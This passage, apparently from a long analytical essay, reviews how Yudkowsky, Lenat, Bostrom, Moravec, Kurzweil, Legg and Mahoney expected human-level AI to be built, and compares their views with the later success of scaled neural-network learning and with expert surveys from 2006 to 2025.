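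By the time Lenat died in 2023, the project had used roughly two thousand person-years of work, and CYC contained tens of millions of rules and facts. His company, Cycorp, had sold applications to businesses and government agencies, so the work had some practical value. But CYC never learned to teach itself by reading, which was supposed to justify entering so much knowledge by hand, and people went on adding to it manually.

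This result is not a fair measure of all mainstream AI. Jed Harris, commenting on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, called CYC and similar efforts "always a sideshow" in money, staff and results, and wrote that serious researchers had moved on to statistical learning. Yudkowsky largely agreed, replying that much of AI had moved far beyond the old days and that his complaint applied mainly to the start-ups and projects that claimed to be building "true AI".

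### Learning sums from the Web

One plan in the parable, to have a machine learn arithmetic by reading the Web, now looks much less foolish than it did in 2007. Such a machine resembles a language model, a large neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the Internet.

Yudkowsky's imaginary machine downloads millions of statements such as "twenty-one plus sixteen equals thirty-seven" and plays them back, so it is another lookup table, filled by a different method. A language model is trained on the same kind of statement, but each one only adjusts its weights slightly. The model has far too few weights to hold a table of all sums. A model with a trillion weights would have one for every eighteen million entries in the 32-bit table. If it adds correctly over a wide range of numbers, it must be using some regularity in the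 sums.

OpenAI tested this on GPT-3, a language model it announced in 2020 and had not trained specifically to do arithmetic. After seeing a few worked examples, the largest version got every two-digit addition right, about 80 percent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 was mostly not repeating sums it had read. But it hadn't fully learned the rule for carrying digits either, or its accuracy would have dropped much less as the numbers got longer. Newer models do far better, and a later section describes what researchers found when they looked inside one as it added.

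In the parable, Yudkowsky wrongly assumed that a system that learned from other people's statements would learn only the statements. He didn't consider that a training procedure might find the regularity behind them, even if the people running it didn't know how the finished network used it. In his own terms, something still had to fill the gap in understanding, but it could be the training procedure rather than a person.

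He had made a similar assumption about networks of labels in the 2002 paper. If someone gave every label a random new name, he wrote, nobody could work out whether "G0025" had once meant "hamburger" or "chair". He cited the philosopher Stevan Harnad, who compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. This is probably right for a small hand-built network. But a language model starts out in much the same position, since it receives text as code numbers that mean nothing to it at first. After training on enough text, it can answer questions about hamburgers and chairs without mixing them up, because people write such different things about them. The amount of text made the difference, and nobody in 2002 had tried anything close to that much.

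This also undercuts Lenat's argument for typing in common knowledge by hand. People seldom write that the dead stay dead, but nearly everything they write about funerals, wills and widows is consistent with it. Learning this unstated fact would help a system predict such text, even if the system started with none of the knowledge that Lenat thought a reader needed.

### Five ways round the problem

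In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky left the parable behind and listed five proposals that he had actually heard.

1. Raise the money for a supercomputer that performs as many operations per second as a brain, and run the most advanced neural-network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for the Internet to become so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it. (He said that half of his interviewers asked about this.)
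3. Program in a huge number of common-sense facts and let the computer reason about how they are related.
4. Scan the brain in enough detail to build a duplicate, part by part.
5. Get hold of a vast amount of computing power and evolve an AI by natural selection.

He complained that all five let people believe they could build an AI without knowing how intelligence works. He wrote that much of their appeal came from imagining oneself "hitting the AI problem with a really big rock". One acquaintance kept insisting that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and could not possibly cost less.

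Yudkowsky said that copying the brain and evolving an AI "will eventually work", given enough time and resources, but he didn't say the same about running neural networks on a brain-sized computer. He didn't explain the difference. His reason was probably that evolution has already produced intelligence once, and a sufficiently exact copy of a brain would do what the brain does. A supercomputer running a neural network would match the brain's speed but otherwise only loosely resemble it, and nobody in 2008 knew whether the resemblance covered the features that matter.

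That was a fair objection to the evidence people were offering. But children learn most of what they know from experience, so the human brain is also evidence that a system can learn this way. That should have counted for something, though it is weaker support than the other two proposals had, because it doesn't show which learning procedure to use or how much of a child's ability is present at birth.

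The essay opens with a man without technical training telling Yudkowsky that intelligence is too hard to understand, so people must find a way to build AI without understanding it. Yudkowsky answers that even if they could, they "wouldn't be able to predict any kind of positive outcome from it", and that for all they knew, the AI would go out and kill orphans.

That is a claim about safety, and it doesn't depend on his doubts about feasibility. The warning becomes urgent only if people can build AI without understanding it, since otherwise there would be no such AI to worry about. The success of scaled learning is therefore evidence against his doubts about feasibility, but not against his warning. A later section discusses whether events have confirmed the warning.

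By October 2013 some of Yudkowsky's colleagues were explicitly distinguishing the easiest way to build AI from the way they thought was safer. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records a discussion in which Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that the easiest and fastest route was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He still wanted to work on a different kind of system, arguing that engineers who care about safety choose a different architecture from the start, as they do for an aircraft's autopilot. Yudkowsky agreed that builders had to think about safety from the start, and said he knew of no technique for making a powerful system "built of arbitrary stuff" safe afterwards.

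Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked whether Yudkowsky would accept a vision system that Google had trained by statistical learning as one part of a safe AI. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy with it, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and the system made no decisions about what to do. He was much more worried about running the algorithms of the day on a computer the size of the Moon. Jacob Steinhardt, another participant, doubted that safety had to come first. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add it. None of the positions in the discussion depended on machine learning failing.

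### How much theory did the first aeroplanes need?

In the 2008 conversation, Yudkowsky's companion also suggests copying the brain neuron by neuron. Yudkowsky replies that it is hard to build a flying machine if all one knows is "that somehow birds magically fly". He says the builder needs a concept of aerodynamic lift, to see how something can fly without being much like a bird. The comparison is odd here, since he says later in the same essay that copying the brain would work. But it expresses his general view well, and the history of flight is documented in enough detail to test that view.

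In 1783 the Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloons carried the first people to fly, but the brothers believed that smoke did the lifting. They had noticed that light cloth rises over a fire, and they built larger and larger versions of what they saw. Balloons are lighter than air and need no wings, so this example only partly answers Yudkowsky, but it shows that people can get a machine into the air by extending an effect they have misunderstood.

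Aeroplanes are a closer match. The Wright brothers did have a concept of lift, which George Cayley had separated from drag about a century earlier. They worked with a formula,

L = k S V² C

where L is the lift in pounds, S is the area of the wing in square feet, V is its speed through the air in miles per hour, k is a constant for air pressure, and C is a number that depends on the shape and angle of the wing. For their 1903 machine, S was 510. With k at 0.0033, a speed of 30 miles per hour and a value of 0.5 for C, the formula gives about 757 pounds, which is close to what the aeroplane weighed with a man on board.

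The formula doesn't give the value of C, and the brothers had no theory for calculating it. They had relied on published figures for their 1901 glider, which produced only about a third of the lift they expected. So they built a wind tunnel out of a wooden box and a fan, tested up to two hundred small wings in it, and recorded how each performed. They also found that the accepted value of k, 0.005, was about 50% too high. Between 1902 and 1918, Martin Kutta, Nikolai Zhukovsky and Ludwig Prandtl worked out the mathematics that explains how a wing's shape produces its lift, but the Wrights used none of it.

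Yudkowsky was right that the Wrights needed more than admiration for birds. They knew which quantity to measure and could tell a better wing from a worse one. That is much closer to what this account has called process understanding than to knowing why a wing works. The conversation in the essay includes only two possibilities, that birds fly by magic or that the engineer grasps the principle. The Wrights were somewhere in between, and so were the people who later trained large neural networks.

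### Did he predict that neural networks would fail?

Readers still disagree about what Yudkowsky was claiming in these essays. Some think he predicted that large neural networks would fail and was wrong. Others think he said only that supporters of these networks had no good reason to expect them to succeed.

The argument that his prediction failed depends partly on what he left out. In a list of five methods he named two that would eventually work, and a reader would conclude that he expected the other three not to. In the parable he put trained neural networks next to quantum arithmetic, as things that confused people suggest. His remark about lift concerns what people can build, not what they are entitled to believe. *Artificial Addition* also states flatly, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't," which leaves no room for lucky success.

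In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admitted that his own expectations had been badly wrong, but recalled that Yudkowsky hadn't expected great advances from "pure scaling of neural networks" either, and had seemed to think that someone would discover a revolutionary "key". This fits Yudkowsky's essays of 2007 and 2008 better than his 2002 paper, where he ridiculed the search for any single Key to AI. He seems to have moved from thinking that the field wanted too simple an answer to thinking that it lacked a basic insight, and under either view a larger network would not be enough.

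Yudkowsky's defenders can point to more careful sentences. Straight after listing the five proposals, he wrote that the belief they share, that one can build an AI without understanding intelligence, "is not necessarily false". When his companion in the conversation praises neural networks for solving problems in ways nobody understands, he replies that people's ignorance can't be what makes the networks work, without denying that they solve problems. He ended the essay by asking researchers not to promise more than they had grounds to. In the comments he called statistical learning "cool" and praised its practitioners for often being able to say what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits. Elsewhere in 2008 he wrote that thirty years without real AI from neural networks did not by itself prove anything about their future.

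We can't tell from his choice of research whether he expected networks to succeed, because he would have wanted a designed AI for safety either way.

Going by the wording alone, Yudkowsky's defenders are right about *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, where he wrote that a method might work even though its supporters reasoned badly. *Artificial Addition* is much harder to defend, because it makes a general prediction that people who try to get around their ignorance will fail, and scaled learning is a large counterexample.

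The charitable reading is of limited help to a forecaster. If nobody in 2008 had good grounds either to expect larger networks to succeed or to rule it out, forecasters should have given that route a substantial probability and watched how it did as computers improved. Someone who learned about AI from these essays is unlikely to have come away with that advice.

Yudkowsky has admitted a later misjudgement more bluntly than some of his defenders admit this one. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that GPT-4 had gone further than he had thought possible by stacking more layers of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky agreed that it had.

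## Who expected machines to learn their way there?

Several people around 2000 expected machines to learn most of what they know, and some of them gave dates that still look reasonable. Their main mistake was in guessing where the learning method would come from.

The idea is about as old as the field. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to program an adult mind. He suggested this partly because programming an adult mind by hand would take so long. He guessed that a machine would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to pass for a person in conversation, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate sixty people might finish in fifty years, if none of their work had to be discarded. He hoped that a child's brain had little built-in mechanism and was mostly blank.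 The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep those that learned well, much as evolution does but faster. Turing also said that the teacher of such a machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it, so he had in mind process understanding without system understanding. He had taught one small child machine a few things, but admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

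### How fast is a brain?

Bostrom took up the child machine again in 1998, and he began by asking how powerful a computer it would need. He multiplied four rough figures for the human brain:

10¹¹ neurons × 5×10³ synapses per neuron × 10² signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5×10¹⁷

He counted each bit as one operation and rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to produce a signal distinguishable from noise.

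He took a lower figure from Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, which scaled up from the retina to the whole brain. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and each signals about ten times a second whether there is an edge or a movement in its patch of the image. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

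The two figures differ a thousandfold because Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate every neuron, while Moravec estimated what an efficient program would need to get the same results as a clump of a thousand neurons without imitating them individually. Somebody has to know how to write that program, and Bostrom admitted that nobody yet knew enough about the cortex to do so.

Sandberg argued in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson 1998) that the retina was a very uncertain guide to the rest of the brain because it was flat and highly optimised. His own count, based on signals passing between columns of about a hundred neurons, came to 10¹⁶. Moravec answered that he would gladly use another part of the brain if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. He also distrusted counts of neural signals, because he thought the final computation mattered and "not the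 fuss in doing it".

Bostrom then converted the operation counts into dates. The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5×10¹² operations per second, and he took Moore's law to mean that computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months. Reaching Moravec's figure would take six doublings, which Bostrom expected between 2004 and 2008. Reaching 2.5×10¹⁷ would take a little over seventeen doublings, or until 2015 at the faster rate and 2024 at the slower one. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such a machine. He also wrote that Moore's law probably had little predictive power more than fifteen years ahead, so the later dates were shaky by his own standard.

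The hardware forecasts still turned out well. An IBM supercomputer had reached 2.6×10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, and another passed 10¹⁷ on the standard benchmark in June 2018. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom 2000) had assumed a longer doubling time of two years and predicted that computers would reach 10¹⁷ before 2019.

But both men estimated how fast a computer must be to run an existing mind, and neither calculated how many operations it would take to train one.

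### A few learning rules and a flexible cortex

Bostrom argued that evolution had not wired each human ability into the brain separately. If it had, people who wanted a machine with the same abilities would have to copy a hopeless amount of detail. In one experiment on newborn ferrets, researchers replaced the normal input to the hearing part of the cortex with nerve fibres carrying signals from the eyes, and the region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Young children can often recover from large injuries to the cortex because other areas take over the lost functions. The cortex also looks much the same across regions, and even across species.

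He concluded that the cortex begins as a fairly general learning device and that most of its specialised parts develop through experience. He thought it plausible that the whole brain used only a handful of learning rules, "maybe as few as two or three". Four years later, Yudkowsky described a mind made of many specialised organs, which is almost the opposite view.

Whales and dolphins were a problem for this argument, because they have bigger cortices than people do but no abstract language that anyone has detected. Bostrom suggested that a small inherited difference might explain this, perhaps that people have a drive, which dolphins lack, to learn about abstract relationships. He had no evidence for such a drive. The experiments on ferrets and blind readers support the argument much better, though they show only that one kind of tissue can learn from several kinds of input, not what learning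 rule it uses.

He thought the main thing missing was a suitable learning rule. Backpropagation was slow for large networks and needed someone to supply the correct output for every example, which seemed impractical to him outside specialised tasks. He had more hope for Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the cells it joins are active together. He acknowledged that nobody had explained how Hebbian learning could do everything the brain does, and he expected that it would have to be combined with learning by reward. He also thought builders might have to hand-code much of the network's starting structure.

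Bostrom had guessed that by 2012 neuroscience would supply what was missing. That year, a network with about 650,000 units won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Earlier studies of the visual cortex had inspired the layout of such networks, but its builders trained it with backpropagation, the learning rule Bostrom had set aside. I think his mistake was judging backpropagation by what it could do on the computers of 1998, even though he projected that computing power would grow by a factor of a hundred thousand.

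He was right about something more basic, that the machine would learn its knowledge instead of having people write it in. He described two approaches, imitating the brain's principles and scanning a particular brain, but allowed in 2000 that there "may be other ways that we have not yet thought of" that would be faster.

In a March 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that his 1998 paper had set out the case for superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was a case against it. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by that date a probability below 50 percent, though readers sometimes treat the paper as a prediction. By superintelligence he meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, so we can't infer from this figure what chance he gave to human-level AI by then.

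### Moravec and the pace of hardware

Moravec went further than Bostrom, claiming that computing power had always determined how fast AI progressed. He had held some version of this view since the early 1970s, when he found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004) traces how Moravec's estimates had changed since then. The table combines that account with figures from *After Life* (Moravec 1989), an article based on his book *Mind Children*.

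| Date of estimate | Operations per second | Basis | When the hardware would be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching in the brain compared with switching in circuits | In about ten years, with a budget like that of the Apollo programme |
| 1980s | 10¹³ | Retina, multiplied by 10,000 | 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, multiplied by 100,000 | Before 2030, in a home computer costing about $1,000 |

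Between the last two rows, his estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold and the budget fell tenfold, but his predicted date hardly changed. Computers had been getting cheaper faster than he had expected, and this happened to offset both changes.

He blamed AI's slow progress on researchers' computers, which had not become faster. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about a million instructions per second. Funding per research group had shrunk as fast as computer prices fell, so researchers kept buying cheaper machines of the same speed. When the computing power available to AI programs began to double every year after 1990, they started to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

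Hanson wasn't satisfied and asked why, if computing power drove progress, the field shouldn't fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have powerful enough computers in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have them in year 14, but ten people could not get through enough trial and error in that time. So Moravec thought human effort mattered, within limits.

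Hanson's other objection was harder to answer. Hanson said many researchers had avoided vision and speech because those problems obviously needed fast computers, and had worked instead on problems where they thought the shortage was knowledge, which faster computers would not supply. Moravec replied that they had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only conscious thought, since most of human intelligence was unconscious and needed both enormous computing power and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson then asked whether researchers could acquire that knowledge as fast as hardware improved. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks could appear in extreme cases, but otherwise restated his view.

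Moravec's own article contained a better reply. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers were about ten times faster, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones of 1998 learned everything that way. A speech recogniser at Carnegie Mellon University had learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings by volunteers. When a program can learn from examples, extra computing power gives it knowledge as well as speed, so Hanson's distinction becomes less clear. Moravec expected learning of all kinds to become more important as computers grew more powerful.

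He also predicted how people would sell the results. Large computers at a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would process big training sets under careful supervision. The factory would then copy the resulting settings into any number of robots, so each would be fully trained from the start. Companies now distribute trained neural networks in much the same way.

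Moravec overlooked what this meant for budgets. In the same article he asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to make one artificial person when real people were so cheap, and he concluded that AI would have to wait for machines costing about $1,000. But if one training run can supply millions of copies, it may be worth far more than twenty million dollars. When a reader named David Villa suggested a large investment in 1998, Moravec replied, correctly at the time, that nobody saw enough need for it. The home hardware he was waiting for arrived roughly when he expected. In 2022 a graphics card priced at about $1,600 could perform about 8×10¹³ operations per second. But by then companies were training the leading AI systems on thousands of more expensive chips, so home computers were a poor guide to when AI would arrive.

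The least accurate part of his forecast was how the software would be developed. In 1989 he wrote that neural networks were best at simple learning of the kind slugs do, and that robotics would make the fastest progress on the hardest problems. Robots would retrace animal evolution, beginning with simple movement and perception, with customers paying for each improvement. He expected general-purpose robots in factories by about 2000. In 1998 he expected robots with the motor skills of a lizard by 2010, and said that learning methods more specialised than neural networks seemed much better for controlling them. Instead, language models learned to write essays and hold conversations before any robot could do ordinary housework.

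Another passage in the 1998 article comes closer to what happened. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape, and advancing computer performance to water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and locomotion and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. This implied that a machine should be able to prove theorems well before it could clear a table. He also put social interaction on the peaks, but much of it now seems to have been easier for machines than he expected.

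### Kurzweil, Legg and lessons from the brain

Kurzweil extended the same hardware trends with more confidence. He complained in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present. In a 2008 article for Scientific American, he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power by around 2020, and he expected the software for intelligence in 2029. O'Keefe (2013) asked him in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* how long it would take to build a working artificial brain, and he replied that he had "consistently said 2029".

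Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. He told Computerworld in about 2005 that new scanners were doubling the amount of data on the brain every year, and that researchers could quickly turn the data from a region into a detailed mathematical model of it. Engineers would learn the brain's methods one region at a time and use them in machines, without needing to copy any particular person's brain.

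His hardware date was too early by his own measure. He estimated that the brain performs about 2×10¹⁶ operations per second, hundreds of times more than $1,000 of equipment could do in 2020. Reverse engineering the brain has not supplied the software either. The people who built large language models did not assemble them from models of brain regions. The date of 2029 may still prove right. If it does, he will deserve credit for taking exponential growth seriously, but much less for explaining how that growth would produce intelligence.

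Legg drew on both Kurzweil and neuroscience. In his annual review of predictions at the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg 2009), his most likely year for roughly human-level AI was 2025, his average was 2028, and he was 90 percent confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He thought computing power was no longer the obstacle, because supercomputers were heading for 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 (they reached that speed in 2022), and that the remaining question was whether people could find the right algorithms.

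Legg had reason to think they were close. Neuroscientists were finding that the brain learns from rewards in much the same way as temporal difference learning, a method AI researchers already used. A system using this method keeps predicting how much reward lies ahead and corrects itself whenever the prediction changes. Legg took such findings as hints that narrowed the search for a working design. But he doubted that research on the cortex would help AI for at least five years, and guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex within ten. One candidate was the deep belief network, a kind of many-layered neural network. He had read that ordinary graphics cards could train large ones about a hundred times faster than standard processors.

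That was a very good guess for 2009. Many-layered networks trained on graphics cards took over the field within a few years, although researchers largely dropped deep belief networks and the other methods on his list.

In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90 percent confident in such a narrow range when other well-informed people disagreed, such as Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and the study of the mind. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both theoretical neuroscience and trends in computing gave similar estimates, but admitted that his sample might be biased. Shulman's doubt was reasonable, and by 2011 Legg's own range had widened. He then gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. That left a 10 percent chance for dates after 2050, whereas his earlier range had left at most 10 percent for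 everything outside 2018 to 2036.

At the end of 2011, he also predicted that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. The closest match I know of is DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play video games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It came out in 2022, about two and a half years after his deadline, and it did not process sound.

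Legg explained his reasons more clearly in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He said he had formed his view in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades. An algorithm that could use them would become increasingly valuable, so people would look hard for one and probably find it. During the 2020s, they would then be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

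This is almost the argument for scaled learning, and it doesn't depend on neuroscience. But Legg was recalling it after scaled learning had succeeded. In the 2009 post, he did write that more computing power would help people find algorithms and let them use less efficient ones. He didn't mention the growth of data or a human lifetime's worth of it, and he gave much more space to the brain. He may well have believed the whole argument in 2001 and written down only part of it. His forecast has been steady. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reported in December 2025 that he still gave even odds that an artificial agent would be able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do by 2028.

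### Predicting the next letter

People interested in compressing files came closest to the training method behind language models. Matt Mahoney, then a doctoral student at the Florida Institute of Technology, argued in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney 1999) that compressing text as well as possible is at least as hard as passing the Turing test.

The connection is that a compressor has to predict. It saves space by giving short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text, and the best code for a passage x has a length of log₂ 1/P(x) bits, where P(x) is the probability of the passage. So a better estimate of P produces a smaller file. Dividing by the number of characters gives a score:

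H = (1/|x|) log₂ 1/P(x)

A program that gives every correct next character a probability of one quarter scores 2 bits per character. With a probability of one half, it scores 1 bit, and lower scores are better. To predict well, the program must assign a higher probability to "roses are red" than to "roses red are", and information about roses also helps.

Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* explained how such a program could hold a conversation. If the program can compute the probability of any text, it can compute the probability of an answer a to a question q as P(qa)/P(q), the probability of the two together divided by that of the question alone. It can then choose among answers with the same frequencies as a person would. A language model generates its replies in essentially this way, one piece of text at a time.

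This also answers one of Bostrom's objections to backpropagation. He couldn't see who would supply the correct output for every example. In text, the next character is the correct output, so a book contains hundreds of thousands of examples that nobody has to label.

Mahoney wanted the program to learn its knowledge because hand-coding had failed for fifty years, and he cited CYC as an example. He called it an open question whether a program could learn language from text alone, but he suspected that people could learn through words anything that a test in words could detect. Sighted people learn that the sky is blue by looking at it, for example, but a blind person can learn it by being told.

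The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's doctoral work, came to compression through theory. He proved in 2000 that an ideal agent in an unknown environment should assume its observations come from the shortest program consistent with all of them. No computer can carry out this procedure in full, so the proof does not show how to build such an agent, but it does connect good compression with good decisions. Legg told Patel that anyone with an extremely good predictor of sequences had solved much of the problem, and could build a general agent by adding search and a reward signal.

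Mahoney even tried to measure how far language models were from human performance. *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling* (Mahoney), a summary of his dissertation work from about 2000, plotted more than thirty published models by size and score. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated from guessing games that people predict English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney extended the trend to that range and concluded that a model would need 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters of training text to reach it. He knew the plot was rough, because different researchers had built the models, and he wanted a smooth line from one model trained on increasing amounts of text. Researchers later drew many such lines and called the fitted formulas scaling laws.

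His estimate of the amount of text was far too low. By 2023 developers were training large language models on trillions of tokens, which are short pieces of text averaging about four characters. That is hundreds of times more text than the top of his range. He also planned to add separate layers for words, meaning and grammar, whereas a large network learns all three from the single task of predicting what comes next.

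The underestimate affected the contest Mahoney helped to design. In 2006 he started a public benchmark for compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia, and Hutter funded a prize for compressing Wikipedia text. Mahoney chose a gigabyte partly because a person reads and hears about that much language in a lifetime. He thought computing power and memory should grow as hardware improved, but the text should stay fixed, because a program given much more text could just count how often phrases occur and would be a worse model. The rules also added the size of the decompression program to the size of the compressed file, so a model much larger than a gigabyte could not win, however well it predicted.

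## What did researchers say when surveyed about the routes?

Surveys give a rough idea of how common these views were. The essays can't show this, because most of the people described so far were defending their own views. In four polls taken between 2006 and 2013, researchers asked people interested in AI when human-level machines would arrive, and added a question or two about how. Brain emulation was popular in one community but had no measurable support among the most-cited AI authors.

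### Seventeen boxes

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the largest of these surveys. Between November 2012 and May 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller invited 549 people in four groups to answer a short online questionnaire, and 170 replied.

| Group | Replies | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | Mostly theorists, often critical of large claims for AI |
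| Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), December 2012 | 72 of 111 | Mostly technical researchers who wanted the field to return to general intelligence |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | Published AI researchers |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | Senior technical researchers, many of them American |

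The questionnaire was about machines that could match or beat a typical person in most professions. In the first question, respondents picked the research approaches they thought might contribute the most to developing such machines, ticking as many of 17 boxes as they liked. The table gives twelve of the results. Its last column, which is not part of the survey, matches each approach to the routes described earlier.

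| Approach | Ticked by | Route it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Hand-built AI |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | Hand-built AI |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Brain-inspired AI |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | Scaled learning |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | All of them |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | Scaled learning |
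| Embodied systems | 34.9% | Learning in a robot body |
| Methods completely unknown at the time | 32.5% | None |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | Brain emulation |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% | Simulated evolution |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | Hand-built AI |
| Robotics | 4.1% | Learning in a robot body |

These percentages show how many respondents ticked each approach, so hand-built AI's large lead over emulation doesn't establish that they thought it was the more likely route. The percentages for all 17 boxes add up to about 474, so the average respondent ticked nearly five. Someone who ticked only emulation, sure that it would come first, counted the same as someone who ticked it along with eight other approaches just in case. An approach can also contribute a great deal without being a route in itself. Cognitive science was ticked most often, perhaps because people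 with very different plans could all expect to learn something from it.

Müller and Bostrom didn't put much weight on the question. They included it partly to make respondents think about what human-level AI would involve before asking when it would arrive, and they called the options an eclectic mix whose details were "not of much significance". They also looked for a connection between the approaches respondents chose and the dates they gave, and found none worth reporting.

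Some respondents seem to have ticked the boxes casually. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven ticked "never" when asked by what year such machines would have a 50% chance of existing.

### Where was machine learning?

The questionnaire had separate boxes for the three ingredients of scaled learning (neural networks, hardware and data) but none for the combination. Between 35 and 40 percent of respondents ticked each box, so the share who ticked all three could be anywhere from zero to 35.5 percent. Even someone who ticked all three might have thought that an important idea was still missing.

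*Questionnaire Experts Comments*, by Müller and Bostrom, collects the remarks that respondents added to their answers. One anonymous respondent wrote that there should have been a box for machine learning in general instead of one for neural networks. Another thought that automatic learning was the only promising field, but expected it to need many decades and methods nobody had yet invented. The computer scientist Bart Selman came closest to describing what happened next when he wrote that big data, growing processing power and AI techniques together seemed to be speeding up progress.

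Others expected progress to come from studying the brain. Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories thought neuroscientists already knew the basic algorithms of more than half the brain regions involved in high-level thought and control. He guessed they would find the remaining principles between 2015 and 2019, and engineers would then use them to build high-level machine intelligence by 2025. He was less hopeful about emulation, which he thought would need several breakthroughs in measurement.

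The survey took place just after a neural network had won the 2012 image-recognition contest, so the 39.6 percent may include some people whom that result had impressed. The contest had not changed how everyone divided up the subject by 2014. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a study guide from that year to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, introduced its two routes as "developing intelligent algorithms by hand" and replicating a human brain in detail. The guide said that a human-level AI would probably have learning as a central feature, but it didn't treat learning as a way to produce the algorithms.

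In a more recent survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 475 AI researchers about scaling directly. The survey was for a report that a panel of 24 experts prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). TechSpot reported that 76 percent of respondents thought adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. The Decoder reported that most expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit symbols and rules. Two thirds of the sample were academics and only 19 percent worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, so the people building the largest models were probably a small part of it.

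These answers are not directly comparable with those of 2012 and 2013, because Müller and Bostrom asked what might contribute the most, while the AAAI asked whether scaling would be enough. A researcher could name neural networks as the biggest contributor and still think something else was required.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found similar doubt in another sample, where 27 percent agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce artificial general intelligence. Opinion also differed widely by group. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, while academics and engineers each averaged 2.4 or less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still calls whether scaling will suffice "arguably the central disagreement" in forecasting artificial general intelligence.

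### Two earlier polls

A 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since the 1956 workshop there. Participants used wireless voting devices to answer multiple-choice questions, two of which concerned the brain. Müller, who attended, later obtained the results from the organisers and published some of them with Bostrom.

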